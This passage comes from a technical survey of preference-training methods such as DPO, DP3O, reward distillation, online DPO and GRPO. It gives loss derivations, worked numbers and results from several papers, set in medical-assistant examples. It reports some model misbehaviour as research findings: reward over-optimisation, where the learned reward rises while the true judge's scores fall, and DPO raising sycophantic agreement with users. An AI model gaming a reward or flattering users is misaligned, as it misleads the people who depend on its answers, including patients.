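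DPO with this loss is called conservative DPO (cDPO). The strength of the update on a pair is $\beta(p_\phi - p_\theta)$, compared with $\beta(1 - p_\theta)$ in ordinary DPO. Training therefore stops widening the margin when the policy's probability matches the soft label, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening it, moving the probability towards 1.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, combine the two losses in a method called DP3O, short for Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization. They train an explicit reward model on the stored pairs, record its probability for each pair, and then train the policy on

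$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, which uses only the reward model's probabilities, to 1, which is ordinary DPO. The mixture is equivalent to a soft label of

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p_\phi$$

and the strength of the update is $\beta(t - p_\theta)$.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability differently. Its loss, $-\log \sigma\big((2p_\phi - 1)\,m_\theta\big)$, shrinks the update on uncertain pairs but sets no stopping point. A pair with a soft label of 0.5 has no effect.

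With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair from the earlier DPO example has an implicit margin of 0.5 and a policy probability of 0.62. Suppose the explicit reward model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.6. A positive update raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's.

| Loss | Update strength | Implicit margin where the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| DPO ($\alpha = 1$) | +0.038 | None |
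| DP3O, $\alpha = 0.5$ | +0.018 | 1.39 |
| Soft label only ($\alpha = 0$) | −0.002 | 0.41 |
| Geometric averaging | +0.010 | None |

The policy is already slightly overconfident relative to the soft label, so an update using that label alone narrows the margin. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.8, and the update widens the margin, as in DPO, but at about half the strength.

At $\beta = 0.1$, stopping at a margin of 0.41 multiplies the winner's odds over the loser by about 58 relative to the reference model, while stopping at 1.39 multiplies them by about a million. Even a half-weight on hard labels thus lets the policy become nearly certain about a pair that the reward model scores as close.

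A high $\alpha$ does have one advantage in safety-critical systems. When $\alpha$ is at least 0.5, the target never falls below 0.5, so the reward model can weaken a specialist's label but can't reverse it.

### How a reward model can improve on its own training labels

A reward model trained on the stored pairs adds no information to them, but its probabilities can be better than the labels because it averages out noise. If 60% of judges would prefer an answer, a single judge's vote has a 40% chance of favouring the other one, and DPO treats either vote as certain. A reward model that has seen many similar pairs can estimate the 60%.

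Zhang and colleagues show that, if the soft labels are the true preference probabilities, the DP3O loss varies no more from one sample of data to another than the DPO loss does. In practice the probabilities are only estimates, and their errors add a bias. The bound on the policy's true loss $R$ contains both effects:

$$R(\pi) \le \hat{R}(\pi) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\hat{V}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}\right) + O\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|p_\phi - p^*\|\big)$$

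Here $\hat{R}$ is the average DP3O loss on the $n$ training pairs, $\hat{V}$ is the variance of that loss across pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The last term measures the reward model's error and is zero when $\alpha = 1$. DP3O therefore improves the bound only if it reduces variance more than it adds bias. The proof assumes the reward model is fixed, but in the experiments it is trained on the same pairs as the policy.

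Averaging works only if the reward model does not memorise the labels. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the human labels in HH-RLHF with random ones and training a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on them for three passes. DPO's training loss fell almost to zero, so the policy had memorised the random labels, while the explicit reward model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. This supports the idea that an explicit reward model can filter out random errors that DPO would learn.

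### A controlled comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a "golden" reward model so that they could compare methods against a known standard. They treated its scores as the truth and used it both to label the training pairs and to grade the finished policies. The prompts came from single-turn HH-RLHF conversations, with 4,700 for training and 2,500 for testing. The policies and the explicit reward model were all 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models, and the explicit reward model learned only from the labelled pairs.

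The golden model's labels were deliberately imperfect. Because they followed Bradley-Terry probabilities, roughly 30% of them favoured the answer with the lower golden score.

Zhang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against the reference model's answers and against the chosen answers in the data, then averaged the two. The comparison included two methods that apply the same smoothing to every label, and reward regression, which trains the policy to match score differences. It also included iterative DPO, in which the reward model labels the policy's new answers over several rounds.

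| Method | Average win rate | Gain in golden reward | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| cDPO, constant smoothing | 54.7% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Robust DPO, constant smoothing | 58.3% | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Reward regression | 64.6% | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 |

DP3O recovered about half of the difference between DPO and iterative DPO and took 42% less time than iterative DPO. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as "comparable to iterative DPO", which is generous for a gap of almost five points. Against the chosen answers in the data, the gap was nearly eight points, with win rates of 53.2% for DP3O and 61.1% for iterative DPO. In the conclusion, they write more carefully that DP3O narrows the gap.

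Constant smoothing gave poor results, which suggests that the benefit comes from giving each pair its own probability. Every value of $\alpha$ below 1 that the researchers tried beat ordinary DPO. Soft labels from a DPO policy's implicit reward gave worse results than soft labels from the explicit reward model.

With 2,500 test prompts, the sampling error on a single win rate is about two points either way, so DP3O's lead over DPO is probably real in this setting. However, a higher golden score does not necessarily mean fewer dangerous errors.

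Tests with larger models give a reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and compared them with published DPO results. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, DP3O raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama. Its average over six other benchmarks also rose. However, scores on two of those benchmarks fell below where they had been before preference training:

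| Model and test | Before | DPO | DP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, general knowledge (MMLU) | 60.1% | 58.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama, general knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9% | 64.3% | 63.2% |
| Mistral, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 28.1% | 21.8% | 23.5% |
| Llama, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 46.3% | 38.7% | 43.3% |

DP3O lost less mathematical ability than DPO but slightly more general knowledge. A developer building a dosing assistant would need to check both separately, because the losses don't show in the average.

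### Wrong labels and confident labels

Zhang and colleagues then flipped a share of the training labels at random and repeated the comparison. The average win rates were:

| Method | No added flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| cDPO, constant smoothing | 54.7% | 42.3% | 37.5% |
| Robust DPO, constant smoothing | 58.3% | 55.0% | 37.1% |
| Reward regression | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
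| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels flipped at random, an answer that judges would prefer 90% of the time wins only 54% of the time, so the labels contain almost no usable signal. DP3O's policy beat the reference model's answers on 54.2% of prompts and DPO's policy did so on 52.1%, so neither had learned much. Iterative DPO made the model much worse than it was before training. Its average win rate was 19.3% after one round, 12.8% after two and 11.3% after three.

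Hard labels from a bad reward model do more damage than soft labels because they discard the model's uncertainty. Suppose the reward model gives the worse of two answers a 0.54 probability of being preferred. If that probability is used as a soft label, DPO stops widening the implicit margin in favour of the worse answer once it reaches 0.16. A hard label rounds the probability up to 1, so DPO keeps widening the margin.

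Random mistakes by human labellers partly cancel out, but a reward model that has wrongly learned to favour, say, longer answers makes the same mistake on every pair, so its hard labels all push the policy towards longer answers. In iterative DPO these errors accumulate, because each round starts from a policy that the previous round has already biased.

The experiment does not isolate this effect, because iterative DPO differs from DP3O in two ways, using both new answers and hard labels. An iterative version of DP3O with soft labels reached 74.3%, compared with 72.7% for iterative DPO, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on data without added flips.

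Soft labels also offer little protection when the reward model is confidently wrong. If it gives a lethal answer a probability of 0.99, the soft label is nearly as harmful as a hard one. Developers therefore need to check calibration, meaning whether answers with a stated probability of 0.8 really are better about 80% of the time. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the source of true preferences and compared three sources of soft labels for DP3O with $\alpha = 0$:

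| Source of soft labels | Accuracy | Average calibration error | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 82.4% | 0.24 | 77.1% |
| Language model trained as a judge | 68.3% | 0.32 | 74.8% |
| Language model prompted as a judge | 52.2% | 0.46 | 70.4% |

The explicit reward model was the best of the three, but its probabilities were off by 24 percentage points on average. The prompted judge was barely more accurate than chance, yet the policy trained on its labels beat the reference model 70% of the time. A high win rate against the reference model is therefore weak evidence that the soft labels were accurate.

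### When soft labels make the policy worse

Furuta and colleagues found that cDPO with a separate soft label for each pair, which is the same loss as DP3O with $\alpha = 0$, often did worse than ordinary DPO. They trained a small PaLM 2 model and used a larger one to supply the probabilities and judge the results. On a data set of plans for everyday tasks, the win rates against GPT-4's plans were 66.2% for DPO, 35.7% for cDPO and 72.4% for geometric averaging.

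Yet cDPO was the most accurate of the three at predicting which answer the judge would prefer. Furuta and colleagues attribute this to the difference between modelling preferences and writing answers. A policy that fits the probabilities accurately stays closer to the original data. If a mediocre answer was very common in that data, it may remain the most likely one, and a system that always writes its most likely answer will write it. DPO exaggerates preferences, which helps in this case.

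Two differences between the experiments may account for the conflict with DP3O's results. Furuta and colleagues made their hard labels by choosing the answer their judge considered more likely to be better, so the labels contained no errors by that judge's standard. In Zhang and colleagues' data, about 30% of the hard labels were wrong, and soft labels could correct some of those errors. Furuta and colleagues also had the policy generate its most likely words, while Zhang and colleagues sampled with some randomness. Operators of a critical system may well want the repeatable answers that come from generating the most likely words, so the weakness of cDPO is relevant to them.

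### Regressing rewards

Reward distillation drops the labels once the reward model has learned from them. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the policy so that its implicit margin equals the explicit one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(m_\phi - m_\theta)^2\big]$$

The motivation for regression is a flaw in DPO on finite data. If every answer appears in only one pair, a sufficiently flexible policy can always reduce the DPO loss by widening the margin, and the choice of $\beta$ does not change the limit. The result can be severe likelihood displacement, with the chosen answers almost as unlikely as the rejected ones and most of the probability on text outside the data. Regression gives each margin a finite target. If the explicit reward model gives a preference probability of 0.6 for a pair, the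 target is 0.41, the same as for a pure soft label.

Fisch and colleagues prove that regression on the true reward yields the RLHF optimum if the training pairs cover every possible answer, which no real data set does. Developers can widen coverage by adding unlabelled pairs, since regression needs only scores. These pairs can include answers with hazards that are rare in the original data. The reward model's accuracy on the added pairs then matters a great deal, because there are no human labels to check its scores against.

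### Pessimism over several reward models

Since any one reward model may be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also consider a set of plausible ones, $r_1, \dots, r_k$, and look for a policy that improves on the reference model even by the least favourable score:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

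A small set of reward models may not include a good one, while a very diverse set will penalise almost any change to the policy, keeping it close to the reference model.

For training, they replace this objective with a version of the distillation loss, where $m_i$ is the margin under reward model $i$:

$$\min_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[(m_i - m_\theta)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$$

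The policy has to match only the reward model that fits it best. The other term makes the policy cautious by penalising it for making the reference model's usual answers unlikely.

When the set of reward models is small, the training loss can give less protection than the worst-case objective. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability, one reward model scores A a point higher, and another scores B a point higher. The optimal policy under the worst-case objective still gives A and B equal probability. But the distillation term falls to zero if the policy matches either reward model, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means choosing the answer that model scores higher more than 99.9% of the time. Only the penalty $\gamma$ discourages this. A developer who wants each reward model in the set to be able to veto dangerous answers therefore can't rely on this loss to ensure it.

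Fisch and colleagues tested the method on a known length bias. They trained an "oracle" reward model on Reddit summaries, relabelled the data with it, and drew training sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs in which the longer summary won varied from 20% to 80% across the sets. The oracle tended to favour longer summaries, so the sets in which shorter ones usually won were misleading. They then trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

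All the distillation methods beat DPO when longer summaries won half the time or less, and the five-model version generally did best there. In those cases, the reward model that best matched the policy often had the opposite bias to the training data. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

The ensemble worked because the researchers knew which bias to vary. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training gave no improvement. A medical developer who suspects that labellers favour confident wording could build subsets around that feature, but this wouldn't help with a bias nobody had thought of.

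On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, distillation had only a small advantage over DPO. The five-model version beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for single-model distillation and 64.2% for DPO. In a direct comparison, single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of the time.

### Comparing the losses on clean labels

Researchers at NVIDIA have placed most of these methods in one framework. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, define a general loss that measures the distance between the implicit margin and a scaled explicit margin:

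$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\big[m_\theta\,\|\,\eta\, m_\phi\big]$$

The number $\eta$ sets the scale of the rewards. If $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared difference, the result is reward distillation. If it is the KL divergence between the two preference probabilities, the result is the soft-label loss, apart from a constant. Ordinary DPO is the KL version with an infinite explicit margin, which treats every chosen answer as infinitely better than the rejected one. NVIDIA had already used the KL version to train Nemotron-4-340B.

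Sun and colleagues compared the losses with a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. It scored several answers to each of 120,000 chat prompts, and each pair combined the highest-scoring answer with a random one. The trained Llama policies then had these win rates over their starting models on new prompts from the same source:

| Offline loss | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
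|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| KL distance (soft labels) | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Squared distance (regression) | 63.3% | 72.1% |

Soft targets did not improve on DPO, even when they reflected exactly how much better each chosen answer was. The same judge chose the answers and graded the policies, so the labels here had no errors and the soft targets had no noise to remove.

Squared distance may do worse because it gives too much weight to large margins. A margin of 4 means a preference probability of 98.2%, and a margin of 8 means 99.97%. The KL distance between these is small, but the squared distance is the same as between margins of 0 and 4. Much of the policy's training may then go toward matching margins on pairs where the preference was already clear.

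Sun and colleagues also replaced the true judge with a reward model learned from the pairs and trained the policy on its own new answers, using the KL loss. The 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate was 57.3%, compared with 70.5% for offline DPO, and the larger policy's was 52.9%. The learned reward rose during training while the true judge's scores fell. All of these runs used soft labels, so soft labels are not enough to prevent reward over-optimisation once the policy produces answers the reward model has never seen.

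## Using the reward model to label the policy's new answers

Iterative DPO did best in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison but worst after they flipped 45% of the labels. It trains the policy on its own latest answers, using a reward model to label which answers are better. These labels therefore reflect the policy's current behaviour, which labels in a fixed data set cannot do.

### The training loop

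A typical version has six steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample $K$ answers to each from the current policy.
2. Score every answer with the explicit reward model.
3. For each prompt, pair the highest-scoring answer (chosen) with the lowest-scoring one (rejected), and skip the prompt if all the scores are equal.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs.
5. After $s$ updates, copy the new weights to the machines that generate answers, and refresh the reference model too if the design calls for it.
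6. Go back to step 1.

The number $s$ controls how recent the answers are. With $s = 1$, every answer comes from the latest policy, and the method is online DPO. If the generating copy never changes, every answer comes from the starting model, and the method is offline DPO. Values of $s$ between these extremes give semi-online DPO.

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gives a clear contrast, but it leaves the other $K-2$ answers out of the loss. Suppose one of eight answers about a painkiller recommends an overdose. This round of training won't penalize that answer if the reward model ranks it fifth, and will teach the policy to prefer it if the reward model ranks it first.

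Refreshing the reference model loosens the limit on drift. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum and the reward model stays the same. Each round then multiplies the previous policy by the same factor, and after $n$ rounds

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,n\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the policy that a single round would produce with $\beta$ divided by $n$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by 148 in one round and by about 3.3 million in three. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a developer who reports only $\beta$ may still give a misleading idea of how far the policy could move.

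Refreshing the reference model anyway has a practical justification. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that online DPO on mathematics was more likely to collapse into very short answers when the reference model stayed fixed, and that the reward on held-out problems fell when this happened.

### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the answers the policy is likely to give. Offline DPO can lose coverage as it trains, because its loss depends only on the answers in the stored pairs.

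Take a prompt with three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 49.5% each and C, which is dangerous, 1%. The data contain only comparisons between A and B, and A wins them. Here are two policies that training might produce:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 98.34% | 0.66% | 1% |
| Policy 2 | 9.93% | 0.07% | 90% |

Both policies have raised the odds of A over B by a factor of about 148, so at $\beta = 0.1$ both have an implicit margin of 0.5 and the same DPO loss. Nothing in the data distinguishes them, although one gives the dangerous answer nine times in ten. Their KL divergences from the reference model differ (about 0.65 for policy 1 and 3.9 for policy 2), but offline DPO never computes this divergence on the policy's own answers.

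Sampling from the current policy solves this problem for common answers. Policy 2 would produce C in almost every batch, and if the reward model scored C below A, training on the new pairs would bring C's probability back down. But the reward model also needs coverage, because it learned from older answers. Lin and colleagues found that even the better kind of score misranks about a third of unfamiliar pairs.

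Online labelling can miss rare errors. In a run with 1,000 prompts and eight answers per prompt, an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 45% chance of never appearing. One in 10,000 was the target failure rate for the Sizewell B shutdown software. Developers can't expect online labelling to remove errors this rare unless they choose prompts that provoke them.

### Offline, semi-online and online training compared

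Lanchantin and colleagues varied $s$ while keeping the rest of the pipeline similar. In each run, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of two tasks. For chat, they took 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and scored the answers with Athene, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known solution, and each DPO pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one.

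They also tested Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that has become a common alternative to PPO. GRPO samples a group of $N$ answers to a prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A(y^i) = r(x,y^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x,y^j)$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. GRPO therefore uses every answer in the group, whereas DPO uses two of them.

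In the results below, GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

| Method | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | not run | not run |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | not run | 78.7% | 49.8 |
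| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

The MATH500 column comes from policies trained on mathematics, and the other two from policies trained on chat. Offline DPO used the same scorers as the other methods, so its lower results are probably due to its old answers rather than worse labels.

On mathematics, generating new answers every 100 updates ($s = 100$) worked as well as generating them at every update. On chat, $s = 100$ was too unstable, and $s = 10$ came close to online DPO on only one of the two benchmarks. GRPO did better than online DPO on one chat benchmark and worse on the other, so these results give no strong reason to prefer either.

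Semi-online training lets separate machines generate many answers in parallel while the policy trains. In a safety-critical project, it would also give specialists time to check some of the new labels before training resumes.

Online DPO on chat greatly improved the win rate but lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. A hospital that monitored only the win rate would have missed this decline in mathematics. The answers also grew longer during training because the reward model favoured length, although both chat benchmarks correct for length to some degree and the researchers selected checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward.

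### Choosing which pairs to label

Labels from a specialist or a large model are expensive, so some methods try to request them only for the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, active preference learning, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. In each cycle, the method kept the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then picked the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward. The paper compared this with picking pairs at random, using the same number of labels.

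Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle took 20.2 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's answers are already relevant enough for training on a random sample of them to work well.

Active selection did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When the model was trained to be harmless using a safety reward model called Beaver, random selection lowered its average accuracy on standard tests by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Only some of the runs collapsed. With active selection, the average change was +0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

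A developer could easily detect a collapse of this kind with an ordinary test of general ability, and could do about twenty random runs in the time one active run takes. The developer could not detect it from the win rate, because with a weak reward model some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by over 10 points.

### Small models as labellers

A cheaper labeller is another way to save money. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained reward models with only 125 or 500 million parameters on 30% of a human-labelled data set and used them to label the rest. They then multiplied the DPO loss on each pair by a weight

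$$w = 2p - 1$$

where $p$ is the labeller's probability that its preferred answer is better. A pair with $p = 0.6$ has a weight of 0.2, and a pair with $p = 0.95$ has a weight of 0.9.

On HH-RLHF, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained this way beat its starting model 75.2% of the time, against 72.7% for ordinary DPO on the full set of human labels. With a smaller OPT policy, DPO on the human labels did better, at 71.9% to 69.9%. Averaged over four data sets, training with the small labellers did better than training on the human labels for both policies.

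This is surprising because the labellers matched the human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs. But another reward model scored the results, and its preferences may be closer to the labellers' than to people's. Each figure also comes from a single run. Before DPO, each policy had supervised training on the answers its own labeller preferred, so the policies started DPO from different models.

The experiment also used a fixed pool of answers. Afzali and colleagues point out that a labeller can easily be reused on new pairs, which makes it attractive for iterative DPO, but their main experiments do not test whether it stays accurate as the policy changes. The weighting is also likely to give little weight to pairs about rare hazards, a drawback it shares with filtering.

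### Re-ranking old samples with an updated reward model

Online DPO takes a lot of computation even when labeling takes little, because most of the computation goes into generating answers. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, estimate that online DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 688 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, while offline DPO takes twice as much. Their own method takes 2.1 times as much as supervised fine-tuning, because it samples answers only once and then keeps re-scoring them as the policy changes.

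The reward model is a small add-on to the policy. At the last token of an answer, a simple linear classifier at each layer of the network reads the hidden representation and estimates whether the answer is safe. A gating function then combines the layers' estimates into one score, $R_h$. Training has four steps:

1. Fit the classifiers to pairs of safer and less safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF.
2. Sample several answers to each safety-related prompt from the policy and use $R_h$ to form preference pairs.
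3. For each batch, recompute the scores and turn them into a soft label, $\gamma = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[R_h(y_w) - R_h(y_l)]\big)$, for the DPO loss. The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the label responds to a difference in scores.
4. Update the reward model on the same batch with the Bradley-Terry loss.

(One of the paper's equations assigns $\gamma$ to the probability that the label is wrong, which would train the policy towards the less safe answer. The later analysis uses it as the probability that the label is right, and anyone who implements the method should do the same.)

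The update in step 4 is necessary because DPO changes the policy's hidden representations, and a classifier fitted to the old ones may misclassify the new ones. The other loops described so far don't have this problem, since their reward models are separate networks that stay fixed.

Updating the reward model on each batch does not correct its original mistakes. $R_h$ set the order of each pair, so if the classifiers initially scored a dangerous answer as safe, each update repeats the error. Correcting it would take labels from outside the loop, such as physicians' judgements of the policy's latest answers. The scorer also shares a network with the policy, which makes it a poor independent check.

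Deng and colleagues used two safety classifiers to measure how often the trained policies gave unsafe answers on three sets of risky prompts. The average rates were:

| Model | Supervised training | Offline DPO | Re-ranking | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 28.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 25.0% | 25.7% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.4% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 4.8% |

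The paper reports an average of 5.9% for the Qwen model after re-ranking, but the six rates behind that figure average 7.2%. Re-ranking recovered about half the difference between offline and online DPO with the smaller Llama model and somewhat more with Qwen. The larger Llama model improved by only one point on average and got worse on Anthropic's red-team prompts, where one classifier marked 24.6% of its answers unsafe, compared with 20.4% after offline DPO. In one test, the score on MMLU, which measures general knowledge, also fell from 45.9% to 43.5%.

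The method assumes that DPO mostly changes how the policy ranks its answers and hardly changes which answers it gives. This fits the form of the optimal policy, which is the reference model with every probability reweighted by the reward, but the reweighting can make rare answers common. An answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 attempts would probably not be among the original samples. If the reward model scores it 0.5 points above the typical answer, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy gives it about once in 70 attempts. The answer would then be missing from the re-ranked data, so the coverage problem returns.

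### DPO before or after reinforcement learning

Many developers now use both DPO and reinforcement learning, and they have to decide which comes first. In 2024, Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last stage replaces the learned reward model with a fixed program that checks each answer (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). *OLMo-Detect* adapts the same recipe to openly licensed data, so the order is still in use.

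*Olmo 3* (2025) also puts DPO between supervised training and reinforcement learning. It reports that DPO teaches the model things that supervised training alone does not and "primes the model for effective reinforcement learning". *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) uses the same order for agents that browse the web, and takes the preferences from a guardrail's verdicts.

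DPO might help the next stage by raising the policy's success rate. If a program marks answers as right or wrong and all the answers in a group get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives GRPO no training signal. With eight answers per prompt, only about 8% of groups contain both right and wrong answers at a 1% success rate, compared with 83% at a 20% success rate. Any earlier training that raises the success rate therefore makes more prompts useful.

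Current open recipes usually train the policy on other models' answers in the DPO stage and use its own new answers only in reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 data are typical. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs that rely on a heuristic about which model wrote the answer, 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations. *WildTrace* (2026) reports an outside rerun of these stages, with one pass over the DPO data followed by 450 steps of GRPO, sampling eight answers to each prompt.

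Faults introduced by DPO can persist through later training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Pairs judged by the GPT model contributed less to the increase than pairs from the heuristic. Rewards from a program that checks mathematics do not discourage flattery. In a clinic, a sycophantic model could accept a patient's wrong guess about a diagnosis.

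A later stage can also undo an earlier one. Lanchantin and colleagues trained policies with online DPO on both chat and mathematics, in different orders:

| Order of training | MATH500 accuracy | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3% | 57.1 |

Using the learned reward model last erased the gains in mathematics, but using the checking program last improved the chat score, possibly because the chat benchmark includes questions on mathematics and code. For a dosing assistant, this result suggests putting exact checks last or training on both rewards together. A program can verify a dose calculation, but most medical advice, such as whether to send someone to hospital, has no exact check.

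### Safety training in agents

Earlier studies found that further training can weaken a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied whether training for helpfulness after safety training also makes agents, which are models that act through tools, less safe.

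He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Before safety training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model guessed 1,500 milligrams twice a day and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked for the intended dose.

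Plaut ran 27 models on every task and had two language models score each attempt for safety and helpfulness, from 0 to 3. He paired attempts at the same task when their scores differed by at least two points, then trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on these pairs with offline DPO. He used half of the tasks for training and half for testing, and never graded a policy with the evaluator that had labelled its training data.

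To measure how much of the safety training survived, he defined

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safe, then helpful}} - S_{\text{helpful only}}}{S_{\text{safe only}} - S_{\text{helpful only}}}$$

where each $S$ is the average safety score after the training named. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training did no damage, and 0 means that it erased the effect of the safety training.

Average persistence was 84% at both $\beta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. In the opposite order, with safety training last, models kept only 11% of their helpfulness gains at $\beta = 0.05$ and 4% at $\beta = 0.1$.

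The second stage used the safety-trained model as its reference, which should keep the policy close to that model. Plaut argues that this does not explain the result, because the first stage also used its own starting model as the reference and still moved the policy much further. He has not ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. The starting models were already fairly helpful and quite unsafe, so safety had more room to improve than helpfulness.

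No order of training produced a policy that was both very safe and very helpful, and neither did training on the two scores together. Across all configurations, safer policies tended to be less helpful ($R^2 = 0.77$). Yet the data included attempts that scored well on both, for example by looking up missing information before acting.

These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to make a safe agent more useful, but they come from one benchmark, offline DPO and a method that trains only a small set of added weights. They may not apply to reinforcement learning, where training keeps reinforcing new behavior that raises the reward. An average also doesn't show which tasks accounted for the lost 16%.

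### What closed laboratories do not disclose

Outsiders can rerun the training stages of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 one at a time, which is unusual. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety evaluations of their leading models, but they generally do not release the preference data, the reward models or full details of the order and settings of the training stages, so it is unclear how many of these models use DPO or how often their developers update a reward model.

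A company that builds a medical product on a closed model therefore doesn't know what kind of training came last, or whether the reward model behind it judged medical answers well. It also can't assume that the developer's safety training will apply to its own use. The four models that Plaut trained had already been through their developers' safety training, and all four scored poorly on safety once they had tools.

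## Separate cost models and limits on harm

Plaut's safer agents tended to be less helpful, and an ordinary reward model combines safety and helpfulness in one score. A clear, detailed answer can therefore outscore a safe one even if it recommends a dangerous dose. Some hybrid pipelines add a cost model, which scores only harm, so that developers can limit harm and maximise helpfulness within that limit. However, most published methods limit the policy's average cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still occasionally give a lethal answer if its other answers are harmless enough.

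### How one score lets helpfulness pay for harm

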